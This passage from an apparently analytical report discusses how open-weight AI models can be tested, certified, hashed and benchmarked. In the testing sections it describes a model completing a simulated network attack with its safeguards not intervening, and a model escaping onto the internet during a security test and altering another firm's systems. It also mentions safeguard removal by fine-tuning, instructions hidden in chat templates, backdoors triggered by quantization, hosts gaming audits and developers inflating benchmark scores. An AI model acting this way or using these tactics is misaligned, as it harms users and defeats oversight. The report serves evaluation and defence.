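The timing of a test matters more for open weights because, as NTIA points out, developers who publish them cannot rescind access. Suppose testing takes three weeks, and one release in 50 has a fault serious enough to justify withholding it. With closed models, developers could release all 50, test them while people use them, and withdraw the bad one after three weeks. With open weights, waiting for the tests delays 49 good models by three weeks each, or 147 weeks of use in total. Releasing at once saves those weeks, but the bad model stays in circulation for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The wait is worthwhile only if the bad model could do enough harm, which is probably not the case for most small models.

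A developer can reduce the drawbacks of delaying the release of a model's weights by first offering the model through its own service. Users get some access in the meantime, and the developer can still change its mind about publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues list this staged deployment among their research priorities because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and revise their safeguards and release plans.

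The British and American institutes used an interval of this kind to test Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot had launched the service but before the date it had set for releasing the weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because it had no active defenders and deliberately included a route to the goal. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

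The institutes' early test gave the public some warning, but it was not a condition of release. The institutes could not delay the release, and their report set no level of capability at which Moonshot should withhold the weights. By late September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) was listing K3 among the capable open-weight models. Releasing K3 may have been reasonable, given how far it was behind the best closed models.

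Z.ai made testing part of its release plan for GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely through its service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations. This account comes partly from Z.ai, which also decided when the evaluations were finished. Still, an independent certifier would want this order of events, and the release shows that a leading Chinese developer can delay publishing a model's weights and still release them openly.

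A service gives outside testers time but usually not enough access, because they cannot edit the weights to see how the model behaves afterwards. Tse and colleagues think an audit of an open-weight model requires full access to the weights and internal states. A developer that wants the model properly tested before release therefore has to give the weights to an evaluator in confidence, or run the tests itself and let outsiders criticise them.

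OpenAI sought outside review of its own tests of gpt-oss-120b, in which it fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. The evaluation group METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about these tests. OpenAI reported adopting nine and gave METR its reasons for declining the others. METR considered six of the 17 most urgent, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. Such a review costs much less than a separate evaluation and can improve the developer's tests, but the developer chooses which advice to follow and produces all the results.

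Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI each decided on their own procedure. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, propose a common rule instead, with tiers of release based on demonstrated safety. A developer could open a model only if it had credible evidence that it could mitigate the risks. It would restrict access or withhold the weights if there was a credible threat of misuse. Without such a rule, they observe, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also criticise Meta for releasing its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

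It is difficult to decide what counts as demonstrated safety. No developer can test every modification that others might make, so a strict standard of proof could keep all highly capable models closed, while a lenient one would change little. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Without such thresholds, a tiered scheme has no agreed way to assign a model to a tier.

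### Whose cooperation a scheme needs

Testing before release requires the developer's help, and an audit of the company requires far more help, including confidential records and staff time. Outcome-based certification depends mainly on the organisations that use the model. The hospital could take part even if Heron's developer ignored the scheme, but the certifier would need the developer's help if it wanted to know how the model was trained.

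Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A Western certifier who wants early access therefore needs Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba to agree, and each may reasonably worry about giving unreleased weights to a body close to a rival government. Z.ai's part in the November framework suggests some willingness to accept outside testing, but the framework only makes recommendations and does not oblige the company to give any particular evaluator access.

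In the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues expect protective measures from both developers and the sites that host models, because those sites control access after release. A site could restrict a model to approved users, for example, but this would help little if another site offered the same files to everyone.

Developers would have a commercial reason to join a voluntary scheme if, for example, a national health service bought only products built on audited models. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements, especially for health and defence. They also propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body that could revoke accreditation, since a rapid increase in demand would otherwise attract bad auditors too.

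These proposals come from a fairly small group of people. Stephen Casper co-wrote the RAND paper, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and commented on the Concordia and Z.ai framework. Patricia Paskov contributed to the RAND paper and *Frontier AI Auditing*. So agreement between the documents is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it might seem.

### Open models and the White House

The US government has so far done little to restrict open-weight models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build its capacity to monitor the models and act as they improved. In September 2026 Mozilla, which advocates open AI, wrote that Washington had recently debated a ban and decided against it.

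A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models for cybersecurity tests. In early August the White House showed companies the details. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. The government would have 30 days to review a model before release. The framework excluded open models, and under its terms nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them once released.

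The exemption gets the timing backwards, because the government would have a month to examine closed models, which a company can withdraw, but no such period for open models, which nobody can recall. The exemption is partly defensible because open models are usually some months behind, so officials will probably have tested a closed model with similar capabilities before an open one appears. But officials would not learn from those tests how well the open model's own safeguards worked, or whether it contained a backdoor.

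On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was now preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework, and it is unclear whether officials made the change. If they did, which open models are included depends on what they mean by "frontier-level". A model three months behind the best closed ones would count under Brundage and colleagues' definition, but might not under the government's.

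The accord of 29 September 2026 is a separate agreement between the White House and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president at the time praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

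In December each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due by the end of January. The pledges are still voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

These commitments apply to companies and do not distinguish between open and closed models. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open weights, and their auditors could examine those releases, but none of the dated commitments requires it. A hospital that chooses an American open-weight model in December 2026 therefore cannot assume that an auditor has examined it. The accord does not cover the Chinese developers of GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, because none of them signed it.

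### Voluntary or compulsory testing

A voluntary scheme can start before legislators agree on a law, and can admit a developer in Beijing on the same terms as one in Paris. Its operators can also change the tests quickly. This matters while methods for estimating the worst case are still poor, because a law could make companies keep using a bad test for years. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would add that a recognised certificate lets careful companies profit from their care.

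Careless developers can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Paskov and colleagues' review covered a period when developers were mostly free to decide how to test, and most model families met none of the four requirements. The hospital can tolerate this because it can insist on a certified model. The public can't protect itself that way, because attackers will use whichever model has a dangerous capability, even if nine out of ten developers withhold it.

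MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants Congress to make risk review compulsory for open and closed models alike. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that public weights are no reason to test the successor less rigorously, since an unmodified open model can misbehave in the same way.

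Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy correctly answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that removal is far easier, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The point about ordinary use is more convincing. Most hospitals will never try to remove Heron's safeguards, and a test of the original model protects those hospitals even if it does nothing to stop criminals.

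Enforcement is a more serious problem. MacCarthy accepts that compulsory review needs a ban on models that fail. Critics argue that a ban would stop law-abiding companies while others downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the computers of large cloud companies, which American law can reach. A ban would probably work best for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. But Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Such groups are also the most able to buy hardware or rent it in another country.

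MacCarthy concedes that the US cannot easily regulate offshore companies, and proposes cooperation with China, with access to the American market as an incentive. That would take a long time to negotiate, and the first models to lose American users might be ones whose developers had merely declined to take part. For now, a compulsory test before release is easiest to justify for a few very capable models whose developers the government can regulate. Hedlin proposes that the United States make developing its own safer open-weight models a national priority. If users switched from Chinese models to these, American rules would also cover more of the models that people run.

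## Fixing which files the result applies to

The name "Heron" does not reliably identify what the laboratory tested, because derivatives share the name and the developer can replace a file in its own repository without renaming the model. A certifier therefore has to record exactly which files it tested and how it ran them, so that users can check whether their own files and setup match.

### Hashes and signatures

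A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. If a single weight changes, the hash is completely different, and it is extremely hard to construct another file with the same hash. Without the developer's help, the laboratory can hash every file of Heron before testing and print the hashes in its report, and the hospital can hash its own download with free software. If the hashes match, the hospital has the files that the laboratory tested.

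A matching hash doesn't show who published the files. To show that, the publisher adds a digital signature made with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed group. The signer lists every file that belongs to the model, with its hash, and signs the whole list. The check therefore fails even if someone replaces only a configuration file and leaves the weights unchanged.

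The format accepts many kinds of key, including keys that people make themselves. A fraudster could alter Heron, sign the altered copy with their own key and obtain a valid signature, so the hospital has to know that the key belongs to Heron's developer.

Even the right signature does not show that a model is good, because signing protects the model only after it has been signed. In an episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the format, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs. If their employer had signed the resulting weights, every signature check would have passed.

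Adoption of model signing is patchy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. The data-science site Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF to sign models during upload and check them on its servers. But in July 2026 Maruseac still described adoption by model hubs, frameworks such as PyTorch and download tools such as Ollama as work to be done. A hospital that downloads Heron from Hugging Face will probably have to compare the hashes itself.

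### Recording how the model ran

Two people with identical files can still get different behaviour, so the certifier should record the numerical precision of the weights and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's text. It should also record the chat template, a small file that wraps each message in the markers the model saw during training; the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is; the maximum answer length; any tools the model can use; and the serving software and hardware.

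Some of these matter far more than others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with various prompts and sampling settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which could be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the choice of scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and instructions) changed Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points.

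The scoring program needs recording too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text on a set of school maths problems. The score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output.

The chat template belongs on the list of hashed files, though it is easy to overlook because it is tiny. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the serving software project vLLM, recommends copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates updated after a particular revision. With the same weights and an older template, the model may use tools badly. Attackers can also hide instructions in a template without changing the weights.

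### The set-up for GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a fairly good example of such a record, with some gaps.

| Item | What CAISI recorded |
|---|---|
| Files | Weights from Hugging Face; no hashes or revision number |
| Precision | FP8 |
| Hardware | Cloud servers with NVIDIA H200, B200 and B300 processors |
| Serving software | Not named |
| Sampling, length limits, system prompt | Z.ai's recommendations, mostly without the values |
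| Reasoning | Maximum, with earlier reasoning preserved |
| Agent software | The standard agent in Inspect, adapted for one benchmark |
| Budget for agent tasks | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens (fragments of text), or 300 messages, depending on the benchmark |
| Added filters | None |

FP8 stores each weight in 8 bits, half as many as the unquantized version of GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the FP8 version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to customers, judging by a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. That makes sense if the aim is to test what most people use. Strictly, though, the result does not cover the 16-bit weights, which are unlikely to perform worse. A 4-bit version made by a third party is much further from what CAISI tested.

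CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions for laying out answers to maths problems. Without it, the maths scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator may overestimate a model by using its developer's recommended settings, or underestimate it by ignoring them. The best solution is to publish the prompt, as CAISI did, so that readers can decide whether it resembles their own use.

CAISI reproduced two scores, on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026, to rule out configuration errors and check that FP8 had not noticeably weakened the model. CAISI's own GPQA-Diamond score of 91.4% has a standard error of about two points, so the comparison could expose a badly broken set-up but not a small loss in performance. Neither benchmark tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests or resists hidden instructions, so an evaluator would have to run some security tests at both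 precisions to check FP8's effect on security.

A second laboratory could closely approximate CAISI's set-up, but it would have to guess the serving software and look up Z.ai's settings, which may have changed since the evaluation. CAISI could have prevented most of these problems with almost no extra work by publishing a page of hashes and a configuration file.

### The same model at different hosts

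CAISI had good reason to avoid hosted versions of GLM-5.2. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to competing hosts of six open models. On a short maths test, Llama 3.3 70B scored from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts. Some of that spread is probably chance. DeepSeek V3.1 got every maths question right at all seven of its hosts. But in larger tests, one host's Llama 3.3 70B was close to the others on knowledge questions and much worse at multi-step reasoning, so an evaluator who asked only knowledge questions would have missed the problem.

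Customers can't easily tell good hosts from bad ones. He and colleagues found almost no relationship between price and accuracy (a median rank correlation of 0.05), though more expensive hosts were faster. Hosts that advertised the same precision sometimes differed sharply in accuracy. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), hosts of the same open models also differ in how much text they accept at once.

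On Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond chart for GLM-4.6, as The Decoder described it, some hosts reached about 80% while others scored below 40%. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, enforced a lower length limit than they advertised, or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. Epoch AI counted all these failures as wrong answers, so a low score doesn't show that a host's weights were damaged. For gpt-oss, one host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so its "low", "medium" and "high" results were the same. Any of these faults would cause problems for a hospital, but most are easier to repair than bad weights.

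Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, ran into the same problem when users complained that the model was unreliable at calling tools. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. Its measures include how often the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's, and the share of its calls that are correctly formatted. In November 2025, for one version of Kimi K2, all calls were correctly formatted at several hosts, but only 72% were at Together. Groq's calls were all correctly formatted, but the cases in which its model called a tool matched Moonshot's less often than Moonshot's suggested minimum. DeepInfra's calls were all correctly formatted with this version but only 87% were with another, so a host's good result with one model is weak evidence about its results with another.

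Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with these hosts, so it benefits if they look worse. Its test also counts any difference from its own service as an error. The results should still worry people who plan to run models themselves, because the free serving programs vLLM and SGLang scored only 76% and 73% on format with the same version of Kimi K2. A hospital using either program could have scored just as low even if its files had the right hashes.

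A certificate for Heron's weights therefore shouldn't carry over to a company that hosts Heron. A scheme could certify a hosted service separately, but it would have to keep checking the service. He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 days and found that the cheapest acceptable host had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases, mostly because of availability, traffic limits and hosts leaving the market, and occasionally because quality had declined.

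### Detecting a substitute

A host can also save money by secretly running a smaller or more heavily quantized model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect this. Asking a model to identify itself reveals at most its family and developer, and the host can instruct the model to give another name. They also trained classifiers to distinguish the text of original models from that of their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

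A dishonest host can also send only some requests to the cheap model, or recognise well-known benchmark questions and answer those with the real one. Moonshot published half of its 4,000 test requests, which helps honest hosts find their mistakes but would also help a dishonest host pass. Cai and colleagues got stronger evidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to each fragment of its answer, but many hosts do not disclose these probabilities.

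Open weights give the auditor an advantage here, because it can run the genuine model and calculate how surprising the host's answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test of this kind that needs only the text of the answers. For each answer the auditor computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise of the *t*-th fragment, the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gave it. Hₜ is the expected surprise at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. Answers from the genuine model should score around zero, and few should score above 3.

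An honest host may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, and this shifts all the scores together. So the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance out near zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The auditor flags the host if there are more of these than the genuine model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

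An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took a few minutes on one processor. In simulated audits using real answers from 26 ordinary, honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When one answer in ten came from another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It failed completely in one case, when the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served by Qwen's own developer. *API-TAIL* also counts FP8 as a legitimate way to serve a model, so a host that promised 16-bit precision but served the model at 8-bit could pass.

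To catch ordinary mistakes, a certifier can use the newer tool that Moonshot AI introduced alongside Kimi K2.6 in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It first checks that the host applies the right settings, then tests images, long mathematical reasoning, tool use and programming. The long mathematics problems expose memory faults and damage from quantization that short questions miss. The full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so it is practical to repeat every few months but not every day.

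A stronger solution is trusted hardware, whose processor signs a statement of which program and weights it ran. Cai and colleagues consider this promising, but it works only if hosts adopt it.

### Derivatives and their parents

When someone fine-tunes or quantizes Heron, the hashes no longer match and the certificate no longer applies. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) gives a good reason to apply this rule even to a change as routine as quantization. Patodiya tested 305 files of models that can write code, all from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, and six solved none. Higher-precision versions of the same models worked.

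Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same quantized weights, so the quantization method had ruined them, not corruption or tampering. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Patodiya repeated the process using an importance matrix, a set of statistics from sample text that shows which weights need the most careful rounding. Three of its four broken versions then solved between 76 and 113 tasks each. But the method without the matrix had worked on a smaller model from the same family, so the method alone did not predict which models would fail. All seven failures were heavily quantized versions of models with at most four billion parameters, and an 8-bit version of a large model is a much smaller worry.

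Fine-tuning can do damage that is harder to notice, because it can remove safeguards while leaving the model just as capable.

A certifier that receives a derivative first needs to know its parent. The uploader usually names one, but a signature from the uploader proves only who made that claim, and a signature on the parent's weights does not cover the new file. In the next version of its format, OpenSSF plans to let people attach signed statements such as "model B is a quantization of model A". These statements will make false claims easier to trace, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

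For quantized models, the certifier can check a file by repeating the quantization and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded the full software environment that produced the files, which is needed to rebuild them reliably. The environment matters because some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one step, while others round after the multiplication. This tiny difference can change how the quantization program rounds a whole block of weights.

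The missing details are not hard to supply. Liu and Tsai tested eight files from a publisher who discloses more than most. Using the precision of each part of the model, copied from the published file, and the right setting for this rounding step, they reproduced the weights in seven of the eight exactly. Making the rounding uniform had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they checked. They could not reproduce an importance matrix from the same sample text, so the publisher has to release the matrix itself. A useful record would include hashes of the parent's weights and the matrix, the precision of each part, and the software version and its settings.

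An exact rebuild proves that the file came from the stated parent by the stated method. The file may still be useless, as Patodiya's broken files show, or malicious, because an attacker can prepare a parent that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

Fine-tuned models are harder to trace, since few people publish everything needed to repeat the training. An investigator can compare a model's weights with those of its suspected parent. Light fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly, so a close match across billions of numbers is strong evidence of a common origin. Heavy retraining weakens the match, merging gives a model several parents, and someone who wants to hide the origin can reorder parts of the network without changing what it does. Casper and colleagues list provenance among the open technical problems for open-weight models. A certifier who knows the parent can tell which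 earlier results are relevant, but the parent's certificate doesn't cover the fine-tuned model.

### What to do when the files change

The simplest rule is that any change to the files voids the certificate. Users can apply it themselves by comparing hashes, and nobody has to argue about whether a change matters. But many people run quantized versions, so this rule would certify files that relatively few users run. A developer who corrected a faulty chat template would also lose the certificate.

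A scheme could instead match the retest to the type of change. A renamed copy with identical hashes needs no test. A new template or system prompt doesn't change the weights but may affect refusals and tool use, so the certifier should repeat those tests. After quantization it should also check accuracy, and after fine-tuning or merging it should repeat the whole set of tests. An uploader may describe the change wrongly, so the certifier should accept "only quantized" as grounds for a lighter test only if it can rebuild the file or has made the quantized version itself.

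The lighter test could be an equivalence test, which asks whether two models differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. Both models answer the same questions. Singh calculates the number of questions needed as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²,

where *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. The two constants allow a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and give an 80% chance of confirming it when the models are equally accurate. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median *d* was 12%. With a margin of two percentage points, that requires 1,855 questions, so the 1,000 exam questions that Heron answered would not be enough. A margin of one point requires about 7,400.

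Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none included a margin set in advance. Two versions of a model can also get similar scores while differing on many answers. In one experiment, two 4-bit versions of the same model scored within 0.6 points of each other on maths problems, but 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were wrong in the first and right in the second. The hospital would want to know whether the new mistakes concerned drug doses, so the certifier should publish the individual answers as well as the totals.

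Patodiya's screen is much faster, running 15 programming tasks in about 30 seconds per file. A follow-up check of 66 files that had passed found none broken. The screen is useful for rejecting useless files before spending money on them, but it can't show that a working file is as good as its parent.

The most practical rule is probably to void the certificate on any change and offer a reduced test for quantized versions with a proven parent. The reduced test should still include security and safeguards, since Singh's and Patodiya's evidence concerns accuracy. Each version that passes would get its own certificate and hashes. Volunteers who quantize models are unlikely to pay for testing, so the certifier could make and test an 8-bit and a 4-bit version of Heron while it still has the original set up. It could also start with the uploaders of the most-used files, because the 198 popular repositories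 in Liu and Tsai's survey came from only 61 publishers.

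## Testing reliability with benchmarks

A reliable model answers correctly and consistently, including on the user's own tasks. A typical benchmark score shows only how often the model answers the benchmark's own questions correctly. CAISI, the US centre, asked for comments on its draft guidance for evaluators, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as an aim in its own right.

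Suppose the hospital gives Heron the same ten letters ten times each, and 80 of the 100 summaries are right. If Heron summarised eight letters correctly every time and two wrongly every time, staff can find out what those two have in common and avoid giving Heron similar ones. But if it summarised each letter correctly eight times out of ten, any letter might be summarised wrongly, and a doctor has to check every summary.

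NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its guidance AI 800-3, describes a group of models that scored about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual arguments. An evaluator can detect this difference only by asking each question several times.

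NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The hospital's letters may be outside even that wider population, so the hospital still needs to test Heron on some of them.

### From a question to a score

In a benchmark run, a program sends each question to the model, marks the answer and averages the marks. For a multiple-choice question, the program compares the model's letter with the correct one, and for a programming task it runs the model's code. Another AI model often marks free-form answers. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from the international network of public evaluators, recommends automated marking for its scale and consistency. But an automated marker can make the same mistake repeatedly, and some models favour their own answers when they act as judges.

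Percentages from different benchmarks can mean different things. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI reports the share of science questions that a model answered correctly. On PortBench, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI reports the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. A program that passes only 42% of its tests is probably useless, whereas a model that scores 42% on GPQA-Diamond has still answered that share of the questions correctly.

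A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five. But users often can't tell which of the five answers is right. Developers also tend to publish scores from the highest reasoning setting. On its page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai tells people who want to reproduce its benchmark results to keep reasoning effort at "max", so a hospital that chooses "low" to save time can't assume it will get the published accuracy.

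### Sampling error

The table gives most of CAISI's capability results for GLM-5.2, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench (software translation, unpublished) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
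| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | not tested | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

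On SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 is 1.7 points ahead of V4 Pro. CAISI's captions describe its error bars as standard errors, which measure how much a score would typically vary by chance. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For 75.3% of 489 tasks this gives 1.95 points, which matches CAISI's ± 2.0, so that margin seems to reflect the limited number of tasks. V4 Pro's ± 2.8 would fit about 250 tasks, but CAISI doesn't explain the difference or say how many times it ran either model.

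If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2.0² + 2.8²), or about 3.4 points. The 95% interval for GLM-5.2's lead then runs from about −5 to +8 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 1.7 points about 60% of the time, so this result doesn't establish which model is better.

Comparing the models task by task would be more precise, because both would face the same easy and hard tasks. If both had attempted all 489 tasks, and on 12% of them one model had succeeded where the other failed, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 percentage points. Even then, a lead of 1.7 points would be weak evidence. Readers can't do this calculation because CAISI published only the totals.

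Scores on small benchmarks need even more caution. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on the 30 problems of another mathematics test, OTIS-AIME 2025. CAISI must have averaged several runs, because a single run with 29 right answers would score 96.7% and one with 30 would score 100%. Repeating the test shows how consistent the model is, but it doesn't add new problems. GPT-5.5 scored 100.0 ± 0.0, but a model that solves all 30 problems could still fail nearly one in ten similar ones.

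Many researchers compare benchmark results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used either.

Error bars also don't account for the effects of the test set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment but 24% in a joint UK AISI and CAISI report two weeks later, and neither report explains the difference. If the later score had a similar standard error, the difference is about twice what chance would typically produce.

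### Contamination and selective reporting

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, and many benchmarks and their answers are available online. Heron answered 820 of 1,000 exam questions correctly. If it had memorised the answers to 300 of them, it would have got only 520 of the other 700 right, or 74%. Its rival, if it scored 78% without memorising any answers, would then be the better model.

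With open weights, an evaluator can compare the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of a question with the probability it assigns to a paraphrase. A large difference suggests that the question was in the training data, but a small one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since the developer may have trained the model on paraphrases.

Developers can also choose which scores to publish, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai published no benchmark results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

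Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates scores. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model to a test with a standard error of two points, the best score will, on average, be about four points too high by luck.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

The best-known open-weight case, from April 2025, concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. Developers can train a model to write in a style that voters like, even though the leaderboard has no answer key that could leak.

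When Meta released Llama 4, a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the Maverick model they could download. They soon noticed that the downloadable model didn't give the same expressive, emoji-filled answers.

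LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see the answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that this version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models.

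*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then showed that the leaderboard had wider problems. A few favoured developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Data from two million contests showed that Meta had privately tested 27 models in the month before Llama 4's release.

Open models were also at a disadvantage. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. This data is valuable for training. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena had also quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers work for Cohere,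 which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this interest and say Cohere's experience there led to the study.

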